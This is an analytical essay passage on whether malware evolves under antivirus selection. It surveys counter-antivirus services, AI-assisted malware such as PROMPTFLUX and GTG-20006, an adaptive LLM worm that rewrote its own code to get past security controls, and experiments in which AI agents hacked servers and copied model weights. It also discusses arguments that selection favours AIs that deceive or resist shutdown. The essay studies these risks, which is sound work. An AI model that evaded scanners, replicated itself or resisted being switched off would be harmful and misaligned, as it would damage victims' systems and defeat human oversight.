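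Several researchers give repacking as a main reason for the high counts. *Applying Graph Analysis for Unsupervised Fast Malware Fingerprinting* (2025) attributes the growth to how easy it is to develop malware, especially by repackaging existing programs. *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (2018) describes how malware writers constantly modify files from the same family, with the same behaviour, so that they look like many different files. The study that unpacked samples from ten malware families found one version for every 26 files. At that ratio, Kaspersky's 522,000 files would be about 20,000 versions. Ten families are too few to make this a real estimate, and a new version is often only a small revision of an old program.

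Counts also depend on where the files come from. Li and colleagues cite more than 107 million new malicious or unwanted programs in 12 months, or about 293,000 a day. VirusTotal received about a million new files a day at the end of 2021, but these included harmless ones. *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (2022) found that one security vendor's products reported 17 times as many files as VirusTotal received, but VirusTotal's files included eight times as much malware.

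Estimates for the same period can differ just as much. *Applying Graph Analysis* cites 94.6 million new samples for February 2017, about 3.4 million a day, but uses 250,000 a day for its own calculations. Growth rates vary too. WatchGuard's *Over 1500% Increase in New, Unique Malware Highlights Growing Security Complexity* (2026) announced a sixteenfold rise in February 2026, whereas Kaspersky's figure for the year rose by only 4.4 percent. The two companies have different customers and cover different periods, but programmers are unlikely to have suddenly written sixteen times as much malware. More frequent repacking could produce such a jump almost overnight.

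These totals don't include how many computers each file reached, so they can't show what share of malicious files appears on only one machine. That share would also depend heavily on the server's settings. According to slides from a 2007 Virus Bulletin conference, Storm's operators repacked the program before every download, in which case each downloaded file would be unique to one victim. If the file instead changed every 15 minutes, as Mathur and Kapoor found, everyone who downloaded it in the same interval would get the same file. With 960 downloads spread evenly over a day, each file would reach ten people.

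A high count does at least reflect the workload of antivirus companies. Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti write in *A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* that one security company can collect more than a million unique files a day. Only a tiny fraction ever attracts a human expert's interest, and software handles the rest. Repacking takes the attacker little effort, and each new file uses some of the company's computing time even when it contains a program the company has known for months.

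### Testing before release

Repacking a program doesn't guarantee that scanners will miss it. An attacker could check by uploading the file to VirusTotal, but legitimate scanning services share the files they receive with antivirus companies, which could then add a signature before the file reached any victims. Criminals therefore set up counter-antivirus services, which run a file through many scanners and keep the results private.

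Scan4You was one of the largest counter antivirus services. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison* describes it as a paid service that ran from at least 2009 until 2016 and had thousands of users at its height. It let them upload files anonymously and promised not to share any information with the antivirus industry. One customer used it to test malware that later stole about 40 million credit and debit card numbers from a retailer's U.S. stores.

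Another customer used Scan4You while developing Citadel, a toolkit that infected more than 11 million computers. The developer connected the toolkit to the service, so people could scan their malware without visiting Scan4You's website. Scanning became a routine step in building the malware, and a program could repeat it as often as necessary.

The antivirus company Trend Micro began investigating Scan4You in 2012 and working with the FBI in 2014. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* reports that the site went offline in May 2017, after the arrest of the two main suspects in Latvia. A jury convicted one of them, Ruslans Bondars, a year later. The judge sentenced him to 14 years and put the losses at $20.5 billion.

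Criminals could also turn to AVCheck, another large counter-antivirus service, until American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized it on May 27, 2025, along with three sites that offered crypting. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* defines crypting as using software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that criminals had used the sites for more than a decade, and that crypting services advertised on criminal forums cost between $15 and $1,000. The FBI linked one of the seized sites, Cryptor.biz, to the developers of the Ryuk ransomware and to at least 37 other investigations.

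Crypting and testing are much more effective together. Suppose the intended victims use ten different scanners, and each scanner independently misses half of all repacked versions. Only one version in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 will get past all ten, so at least one scanner will almost certainly catch a version released at random. But an attacker who can repack and test automatically will find one that evades them all after about 1,000 attempts on average. Real scanners tend to miss some of the same files, so the attacker should need fewer attempts.

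The attacker discards the failures before any victim sees them. If the attacker had released all 1,024 versions, antivirus companies would probably have received copies of many of them and could have compared those with the one that got through. Because the attacker tests privately, the companies can find only the version that passed. They can't tell whether nearly everything the attacker's packer makes escapes detection or whether it took 1,000 attempts to make one version that does.

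This is a serious gap in the historical evidence on selection. IBM's incident records missed infections that nobody noticed, but the viruses in them had spread without their writers first removing all the copies that scanners could find. When developers test their malware before release, much of the removal happens before the data begin, so even a researcher who followed every released file from its first day could miss the stage at which most versions failed. The services' own logs might fill this gap, but the public statements about the seizures describe customers and losses rather than the results of individual scans.

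Even when an attacker tests a file against scanners before release, later removal still affects how long each version is useful and how often the attacker has to repack the malware. The test shows only how scanners respond that day, and they may have a signature for the file the next morning.

### Files, programs and the people behind them

Storm's individual files were useful for minutes or hours, but Storm lasted because its operators kept replacing them. Levchenko and his co-authors called it one of the longest-lived and most successful bots ever. It had strain persistence in a loose sense, but its operators also kept revising the program, so its copies don't fit the definition of a single strain. Viruses of the 1990s could last for more than a year without such revisions.

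The operators outlasted Storm too. The botnet went quiet one autumn, and researchers were beginning to dismiss it when a new one called Waledac appeared. Dark Reading's *New And Improved Storm Botnet Morphing Valentine's Malware* reports that researchers had confirmed Storm's operators were behind it. Waledac used stronger encryption, and its computers communicated through ordinary web traffic, which was harder to pick out than Storm's peer-to-peer traffic. Joe Stewart, who had studied Storm's code, said the two programs were completely different. A family tree based on shared code would therefore show Storm ending and an unrelated program replacing it.

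Storm's operators were one group that learned from experience. They did not produce other groups that inherited their methods, so the group is still not the thing that evolves. Scan4You and AVCheck also lasted for years without making copies of themselves. Closing some services changes which ones remain, but it doesn't cause evolution without reproduction.

A toolkit comes closer. Each of Citadel's customers could use it to build their own malware, which could inherit the toolkit's features. But that malware couldn't produce another toolkit. Somebody had to copy and modify the toolkit itself, as programmers did with Mirai's leaked source code. Source code can meet Lewontin's conditions, even though people have to copy it, because it can have many descendants, pass on its features and be more or less successful at getting copied.

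Techniques can reproduce in the same way. Mathur and Kapoor expected other attackers to adopt server-side repacking after Storm's success. Lavasoft's examples show that others did use it, but not who learned it from whom. The technique remained in use long after Storm had gone, which is trait persistence. Scanners could do little to remove it because they couldn't reach the server that did the repacking.

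Police can take down the servers. In June 2026 they acted against three services that rented malware to other criminals, including StealC (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'*). Less than five months later, Europol and nine countries dismantled malware networks that again included StealC (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). Either the first operation missed part of the network or somebody rebuilt it. Takedowns like these favour operators who can hide their identities and replace their servers quickly, abilities that depend very little on a file's appearance.

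### Breeding or product testing?

Discarding the versions that scanners detect resembles Darwin's methodical selection, with a clean scan as the breeder's standard. The variation can be random, and the attacker doesn't need to understand why one version passed and another failed, just as a breeder doesn't need to understand genetics. Someone who pays for crypting may know very little about packers or scanners.

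But selective breeding also requires the chosen animals to pass on their traits. Suppose the attacker in the example finds the one version in 1,024 that gets past all ten scanners and uses it until they detect it. If the attacker then returns to the original program and repacks it at random, the next version again has a one in 1,024 chance of getting past them all. After a hundred rounds, the attacker has released a hundred well-disguised files, but the packer is no better at disguising them than it was at the start.

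If the attacker makes the next version from the one that passed, the process becomes breeding, and small changes that happen to help can accumulate even if nobody knows what they do. The released files might look the same whether or not the attacker does this, so to tell, a researcher would need to know which version each file came from.

Software companies also test new versions and discard the ones that fail, but this is not usually considered evolution, because their programmers look at what went wrong and fix it. A malware developer can use a counter-antivirus service the same way, working out which part of the program sets off a scanner and rewriting that part. The service then provides information, but the improvement comes mostly from the developer's understanding of the problem. Godfrey-Smith allows for this kind of directed variation, in which selection explains less of the result.

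Storm probably involved some of both. Its keys changed too often for any one of them to matter to later files. The decryptor's instructions carried over from file to file for a couple of days, or nearly 200 files at one every 15 minutes, and the calculation behind them lasted for weeks. These parts were inherited long enough for selection to act on them. The operators were selecting if they kept each decryptor until scanners caught it, but not if they replaced it every two days regardless. Mathur and Kapoor recorded when the changes happened but not what prompted them.

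Product testing seems to describe crypting services better than selection does. Customers paid for a file that scanners would miss that day, which a service could supply without improving its packer. Developers still had to improve the packers as scanners changed, and those improvements outlasted any single file. The published accounts of Scan4You and AVCheck don't describe developers keeping random changes that happened to pass the scans. Programmers could see exactly which scanners caught their work, so they had little reason to rely on random changes.

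## What changes when machines do the rewriting and the testing?

Scanner-testing services showed attackers which products recognised a file, but a programmer still had to work out why and change the code. Language models can now do both. Some malware authors have built requests to a language model into their malware, so that it could obtain new code while running. One espionage group instead used language models outside the malware to rebuild it between attacks, much as Storm's operators kept their packer on a server. Researchers have also built experimental worms that use a language model to spread.

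### A program that asked for its own disguise

In June 2025 Google's security researchers found PROMPTFLUX, a Windows script that installs other software. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes its "Thinking Robot" component, which regularly queried Google's Gemini model for new code to evade antivirus software. The prompts specified code-only replies so that no person would have to read them.

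The program saved the answers in a log file but never used them, because its author had disabled the function that would have used them. Another version prompted Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour. Each rewrite had to keep the decoy installer, the program's key for accessing Gemini, and the instructions for requesting the next rewrite.

PROMPTFLUX also tried to copy itself to removable drives and shared folders, so the hourly version was designed much like a metamorphic virus. In the 1990s, Apparition rewrote its own source code, but only by adding or removing junk code. A language model can change what a program does, which would supply the functional variation that Iliopoulos and colleagues thought malware lacked. Each rewrite would also start from the previous one, so useful changes could build up.

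However, the design had no step for checking whether a rewritten copy still worked or whether scanners missed it. Suppose each rewrite has a 99 percent chance of leaving the program working. After a week of hourly rewrites, 168 in all, about 18 percent of copies would still work. A copy that lost the instructions for rewriting itself would avoid this risk, like the mutant in Sperl's experiment that stopped mutating. Such copies would probably come to outnumber the rest unless scanners removed them.

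Google found no sign that PROMPTFLUX could compromise a victim's computer, and it disabled the accounts and other resources behind the malware. Critics thought even the idea was weak. In *AI Autopsy* (O’Flaherty, 2025), the security consultant Tony Gee summarised an argument by Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm in 2017, that PROMPTFLUX contained no method of evading antivirus software and relied on Gemini for one, but Gemini had none. "So in short, it doesn't work," Gee concluded. David Sancho of Trend Micro added that malware of this kind stops working whenever the outside service is down, and that a request to Gemini stands out on a network where nobody uses it.

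Hutchins gave his view to Scholes (2026) in *AI malware*, a post for his employer, the security company Expel. He said that self-rewriting code has existed for decades and that criminals can buy versions that work very well, so they have little reason to use a worse one just because it involves AI. He also pointed out that behavioural detection ignores what the code looks like.

Hutchins had tried writing malware with language models. The results mostly didn't work when he posed as a beginner, and when he posed as someone with moderate skill, they worked but used very common techniques, which antivirus products are most likely to catch. If he is right, a language model's changes are directed, but often towards code that is easier to detect. The attacker can correct for this by testing each result and rejecting the ones that scanners recognise, which PROMPTFLUX did not do.

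Some of the criticism went too far. Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (2025) dismissed all five programs in Google's report, but Google had seen three of them in real operations. One was Fruitshell, the script from which other attackers copied a comment addressed to AI. Russian government hackers used another, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It did not rewrite itself, but it queried a language model for commands to collect a victim's documents.

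Such programs were still rare at the time. Between December 2024 and June 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, searched its customers' computers for 405 malware samples with some connection to AI, which could be as slight as having "ChatGPT" in the file name. It found 12 of them, or 3 percent. IBM had found about 5 percent of known viruses among its customers in the 1990s, so most malware in a collection is normally nearly absent from real computers.

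### Rebuilding the malware after each detection

The espionage group restored the testing step. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes the group, which used Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic calls it GTG-20006 and considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies and makers of military drones.

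The group's toolkit included two families of Windows malware, tools for attacking phones, a program that stole passwords from browsers, and a system for sending deceptive emails. AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using other software, monitored whether security products detected these tools. When a product did, the agents modified and rebuilt the malware. The group had designed the agents to repeat this until the malware went undetected. Victims' computers then downloaded the new version from disposable servers. People chose the targets, reviewed the stolen data, and otherwise stepped in mainly to refine the agents' written instructions.

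Espionage groups had long replaced their tools after defenders learned to recognise them. But developing a replacement took time and money, so each new signature put a burden on the attacker. Anthropic argues that AI has shifted this burden back to defenders. It adds that capable attackers can now, "at least in theory", evade traditional detections faster than defenders can develop and distribute them.

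The hedge is necessary because Anthropic does not report how many times the agents rebuilt the malware, how long a rebuild took or how often one succeeded. It also doesn't report how long the new versions stayed undetected or how quickly antivirus companies responded, so readers can't tell whether the agents or the companies were faster. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the account without adding independent measurements.

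Those times affect how often the group has an undetected version. Suppose antivirus companies need two days to detect each new version. If a programmer then needs a week to replace it, the group has an undetected version for two days in every nine, or 22 percent of the time. If agents need two hours, it has one for 48 hours in every 50, or 96 percent. If the companies cut their detection time to one day, the share falls from 22 to 12.5 percent with the programmer, but only from 96 to 92 percent with the agents.

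The example assumes that every rebuild succeeds and that a small change is enough. Both assumptions are plausible for what Anthropic calls static detections, which examine a file without running it. If a product detects something that the malware has to do, such as reading the browser's stored passwords, the agents must find another way to do it, and there may not be one. The group doesn't seem to have relied on rebuilding alone, since some of its Windows malware also blocked security updates to keep new signatures from reaching the victim's computer. Conficker had done much the same in 2008.

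Despite the missing figures, the case fills a gap in the older evidence. Mathur and Kapoor could see when Storm's decryptor changed but not whether detection had prompted the change. In this case, detection prompted the changes by design. Anthropic could see this because the attackers used its models, whereas antivirus companies usually see only the versions that attackers release.

### How much does understanding the scanner help?

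Attackers could already repack a program at random and test it until a version passed every scanner. In the earlier example of ten scanners that each miss half of all versions, this takes about 1,024 attempts on average. Suppose instead that each scanner checks a different part of the program, and the attacker changes only the parts that scanners flag. About five scanners flag the first version. Each flagged part needs two random changes on average before its scanner misses it, so about ten changes are enough.

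An agent that understood exactly what had triggered each scanner would need only five changes. Most of the reduction therefore comes from inheriting the parts that passed, which helps an attacker even when the changes are random. Understanding the scanner only halves the number of changes still needed. Real scanners overlap and examine behaviour as well, so understanding probably matters more in practice.

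GTG-20006's versions probably inherited from one another. Anthropic writes that the group used Claude to identify and modify whatever security products had flagged, which suggests that the rest carried over. But inheritance alone isn't selection, and Anthropic doesn't describe the group choosing the best of several competing versions as the parent of the next. If each version replaced the one before, the selection term in the Price equation was zero and all the improvement came from the rewriting.

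In that respect, the agents did what a programmer with access to a scanner-testing service could have done in 2010, but faster and at lower cost.

### Faster and cheaper attacks

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) came to a similar view of AI-assisted attacks in general. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen such attacks increase since September. AI made attackers faster and more persistent and lowered their costs. But the agency said in a statement on November 24 that attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, and that their tools gave them no capabilities beyond those they would typically have.

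Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, agreed that month. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, quotes him as saying that attackers still mostly go after known problems that nobody has fixed, but much faster and on a larger scale. Google discovered one system that examined software updates to find which flaws they fixed, then tried to attack computers that had not yet installed the updates.

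These statements are mainly about how attackers get into computers, so they don't confirm that AI has made malware harder to remove. Google addressed that more directly in another 2026 update, reporting that AI coding tools had sped up the development of polymorphic malware. It also linked malware containing AI-generated decoy code to suspected Russian groups. Polymorphism dates from 1990 and included useless code from the start, so here too the change was in speed.

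The NCSC's assessment may not hold for long. In December the NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation. This is consistent with the November statement, since attackers may not yet have used everything the newest models can do.

### A worm that adapts to each computer

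Neither PROMPTFLUX nor GTG-20006's malware was much of a test of evolution, because the first did not work and the second did not copy itself. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a worm that worked and copied itself. Earlier worms such as Conficker carried a fixed set of ways to get into a computer, so closing those off could stop them. The new worm used a language model to examine each computer and devise a way into it. The model was freely available and could run on a single powerful graphics processor, so no company could cut off the worm's access to it the way Google had cut off PROMPTFLUX's.

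The researchers released the worm in an isolated network of 33 virtual computers, each with at least one deliberate weakness. They repeated the experiment 15 times and let it run for seven days each time without human help.

On average, the worm gained full control of 23.1 computers and copied itself to 20.4, or 62 percent of the network. The longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations and never exceeded seven. Only 44 percent of its attempts to take control of a computer succeeded. The rest usually failed because the model made mistakes in the code it wrote. But when one copy failed, others could try the same computer with a different approach. The worm needed about five days to reach half the network, which is very slow for a worm.

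Each new copy of the worm inherited a list of the computers its parent had not yet reached. All copies shared the passwords they found, so one copy could use a password moments after another found it. This helped the worm spread through that network, but the language model never changed, so a fifth-generation copy had more information than the first but was no better at using it.

Sharing information so widely also weakens selection between copies. When a trypanosome switches to a new coat, only its own descendants inherit the coat, so they can outgrow the others. But when one copy of the worm finds a password, every copy gets it. The worm as a whole does better, but the finder's descendants gain no advantage over the other copies and so don't replace them.

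The worm sometimes rewrote its own code without instructions to do so, either after failed attempts or to get around security controls on the computer it was using. These changes are potentially the functional variation that earlier malware lacked, and they are much more likely to be useful than the random bytes that Flibi copied from other files. To contribute to evolution, the rewritten code would also have to pass to later copies and help them spread. The average results do not separate altered copies from unaltered ones, and five generations would leave little time for one kind to displace the other.

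The experiment could not select for evading removal, because the network had no antivirus software. Guan and colleagues also deliberately left out polymorphic code and other ways of hiding the worm. Real networks have many computers without an obvious weakness, so the 62 percent figure can't be used to predict how far such a worm would spread in an office.

In the main experiment, the copies also used a shared pool of processors instead of each installing its own language model. The researchers tested installation separately, and it succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

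### Copying the model as well

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on model copying by Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI capabilities. The researchers told AI agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable server and set up a working language model there. The agents had to copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the software that lets it act as an agent. An attempt counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

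| Model that carried out the attempt | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |

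Air and colleagues report the rates without refusals, which is a reasonable way to measure ability because an attacker can reword the request or retrain an open model not to refuse. The rates rose quickly between Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

The 81 percent does not measure self-replication, however, because the Claude and GPT models run on their developers' computers and could not copy their own weights. Agents using those models installed Qwen3.5-122B instead, so an agent that succeeded 81 percent of the time produced a copy of a model that succeeded 19 percent of the time. The copy did not inherit the agent's ability, and selection could not have favoured that ability for more than one generation. Only the Qwen models passed on their own abilities, as evolution requires.

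Air and colleagues also had copies of Qwen3.5-122B make further copies. The success rate was 19 percent in the first step, 9 percent in the second and 6 percent in the third. Each step used different targets, so the decline doesn't show that the copies got worse. In the later steps, the agents gained control of the server more often but failed more often at setting up the new copy.

To reach the epidemic threshold, below which a virus dies out, each copy must leave one successor on average. At a 19 percent success rate, that takes more than five attempts, and at 6 percent it takes about 16. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failed attempts take as long, a copy with the 19 percent rate has to survive for roughly three to five hours. If defenders usually find copies sooner, the virus dies out even though each copy is able to reproduce.

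In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B completed three steps in a row, on servers in four countries, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Nobody intervened after the first instruction. If each step has a 33 percent chance of success, all three would succeed about once in 27 attempts, so the demonstration shows that such a chain is possible but not how often to expect one.

The agents chose different folders, startup scripts and methods of transferring the weights, which could make the copies harder to detect. But each agent made these choices when it installed the next copy, so a successful arrangement, like a polymorphic virus's decryptor, would not necessarily pass to later generations. Some agents downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from the computer they were using. In those cases, if a copy's weights had changed for the better, its offspring would not have inherited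 the improvement.

In the three-step demonstration, each agent forwarded the original instruction to the next server to direct the new copy. The copies therefore inherited the goal, and in principle a changed instruction could have passed to every later copy. The researchers kept the instruction identical throughout and chose easy targets with no defences.

### Where people are still involved

The cases differ in which parts of the process people had handed over to machines.

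| Case | What changes the code | What tests the result | What the next version keeps | Who set the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymorphic virus | its mutation engine | scanners, after release | the body and engine, but not the decryptor | the virus writer |
| PROMPTFLUX, hourly version | Gemini | nothing before release | whatever the last rewrite left in place | its author |
| GTG-20006 | AI agents | AI agents, using security products | probably the parts that no product flagged | the espionage group |
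| Worm by Guan and colleagues | occasionally the worm itself | success or failure in spreading, with no scanners | the program and a list of remaining targets | the researchers |
| Copying experiment by Air and colleagues | nothing, though installations vary | whether the new copy responds | the model, its software and the instruction | the researchers |

No case combines copying without human help, code changes that pass to later copies, and removal by a scanner. GTG-20006 involved scanners, but its malware was distributed from servers instead of copying itself. The worm copied itself and sometimes changed its code, but there was no attempt to remove it. An attacker could plausibly combine self-copying with disguises that evade scanners, since the worm's designers left disguises out for safety, not because they were hard to add.

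People also set the goal in every case, and the NCSC expects this to continue for now. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it considers AI unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but expects them to pursue it faster and on a larger scale.

### Would selection favour AI that preserves itself?

Some researchers expect selection to matter for AI systems in general, including ones that nobody designed to cause harm. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues this in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He begins with conditions like Lewontin's: there will be many different AI systems, new ones will resemble earlier ones, and some kinds will spread more than others. The systems don't have to copy themselves, because developers can carry a successful design from one to the next.

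Hendrycks expects competition to push even companies and armed forces that would prefer to be careful into giving AI systems more independence. Over time, systems that are good at spreading themselves should displace the rest. This selection could favour systems that deceive people, gain power or resist being switched off. He calls such systems selfish in the sense that biologists call genes selfish, which doesn't require a conscious wish to survive.

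Malware supports part of this argument. Antivirus removals favoured whatever the scanners missed, although the companies never wanted the remaining malware to be harder to find. The programs also needed no goals of their own. Conficker and Sality disabled security software because their creators had written them to, and this helped them last. Techniques such as server-side repacking also stayed in use long after the programs that introduced them had disappeared, which fits Hendrycks's view that people can do the copying.

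But programmers wrote nearly all of these defences on purpose. Malware shows that a program can last longer by resisting removal, but it is much weaker evidence about whether selection would produce that resistance where nobody wanted it. When malicious code changed by accident, it mostly lost functions or kept working as before. Avida's organisms did evolve a way around a removal test, but Avida was designed to make evolution possible. Even when programmers built in resistance to removal, it was not always decisive. The polymorphic viruses of the 1990s remained less common than the Form virus.

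Malware is also a poor comparison because its victims don't want it, so it lasts only until someone finds and removes it. An AI product can last because customers like it and pay for it, and making it more useful may help it spread far more than making it hard to switch off. A product could also become hard to switch off because people depend on it. Viruses don't last for that reason, so we can't use the history of malware to estimate how strong this effect might be.

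### Domesticated or feral?

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply to Hendrycks in *The selfish machine?* They accept that AI development could meet the minimal definition of natural selection, but they use Godfrey-Smith's work to argue that some evolutionary processes are more Darwinian than others. The more that intelligent people direct the changes and choose the results, the less reason there is to expect AI systems to have the selfish traits of wild animals.

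Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to domestication. Developers choose the traits they want, which could include obedience and a lack of aggression, just as breeders chose docile animals. Even a fiercely competitive market need not favour selfish AI if customers prefer obedient AI. However, Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they went "feral", reproducing and competing without human supervision.

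Most of the history of malware looks like domestication, because people wrote the code, tested it, kept what worked and copied one another's best ideas. The resulting malware generally did what its operators wanted. Computers infected with Storm sent whatever spam its operators requested, and the malware that GTG-20006's agents rebuilt still served the group's purposes. Decades of removal made malware better at hiding without giving it goals that conflicted with its authors' goals.

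That obedience did not protect anyone else, because domestication favours traits that suit whoever does the selecting, and malware writers selected for programs that harmed other people. An obedient AI is likewise dangerous to others if the people it obeys want to harm them. This doesn't refute Boudry and Friederich, who ask whether AI systems would turn against the people who develop and use them.

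Foresight also has limits when people select by appearance. The farmers who weeded rice paddies knew what they wanted, and they still ended up with barnyard grass that looked like rice. An AI developer that discards every model that fails a safety test could have a similar problem, since a model may pass because it is safe or because the test misses its flaws. But the developer has more control than the farmers or the antivirus companies had. It can examine the model, change how it trains the next one and use a different test, and it has no opponent writing new models to defeat that test. The arms race between virus writers and scanners is therefore a poor analogy for ordinary AI development, and probably makes it look more hostile than it is.

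The comparison errs in the other direction for feral AI. Ordinary viruses were feral as soon as their authors released them, and Conficker kept infecting computers for years after its owners had abandoned it. Yet neither became steadily better at avoiding removal, because most copies were exact and most random changes were useless or harmful. A worm that can rewrite its own code in response to failure does not have this limitation. Older malware's failure to evolve is therefore least reassuring for feral AI, the case Boudry and Friederich treat as an exception.
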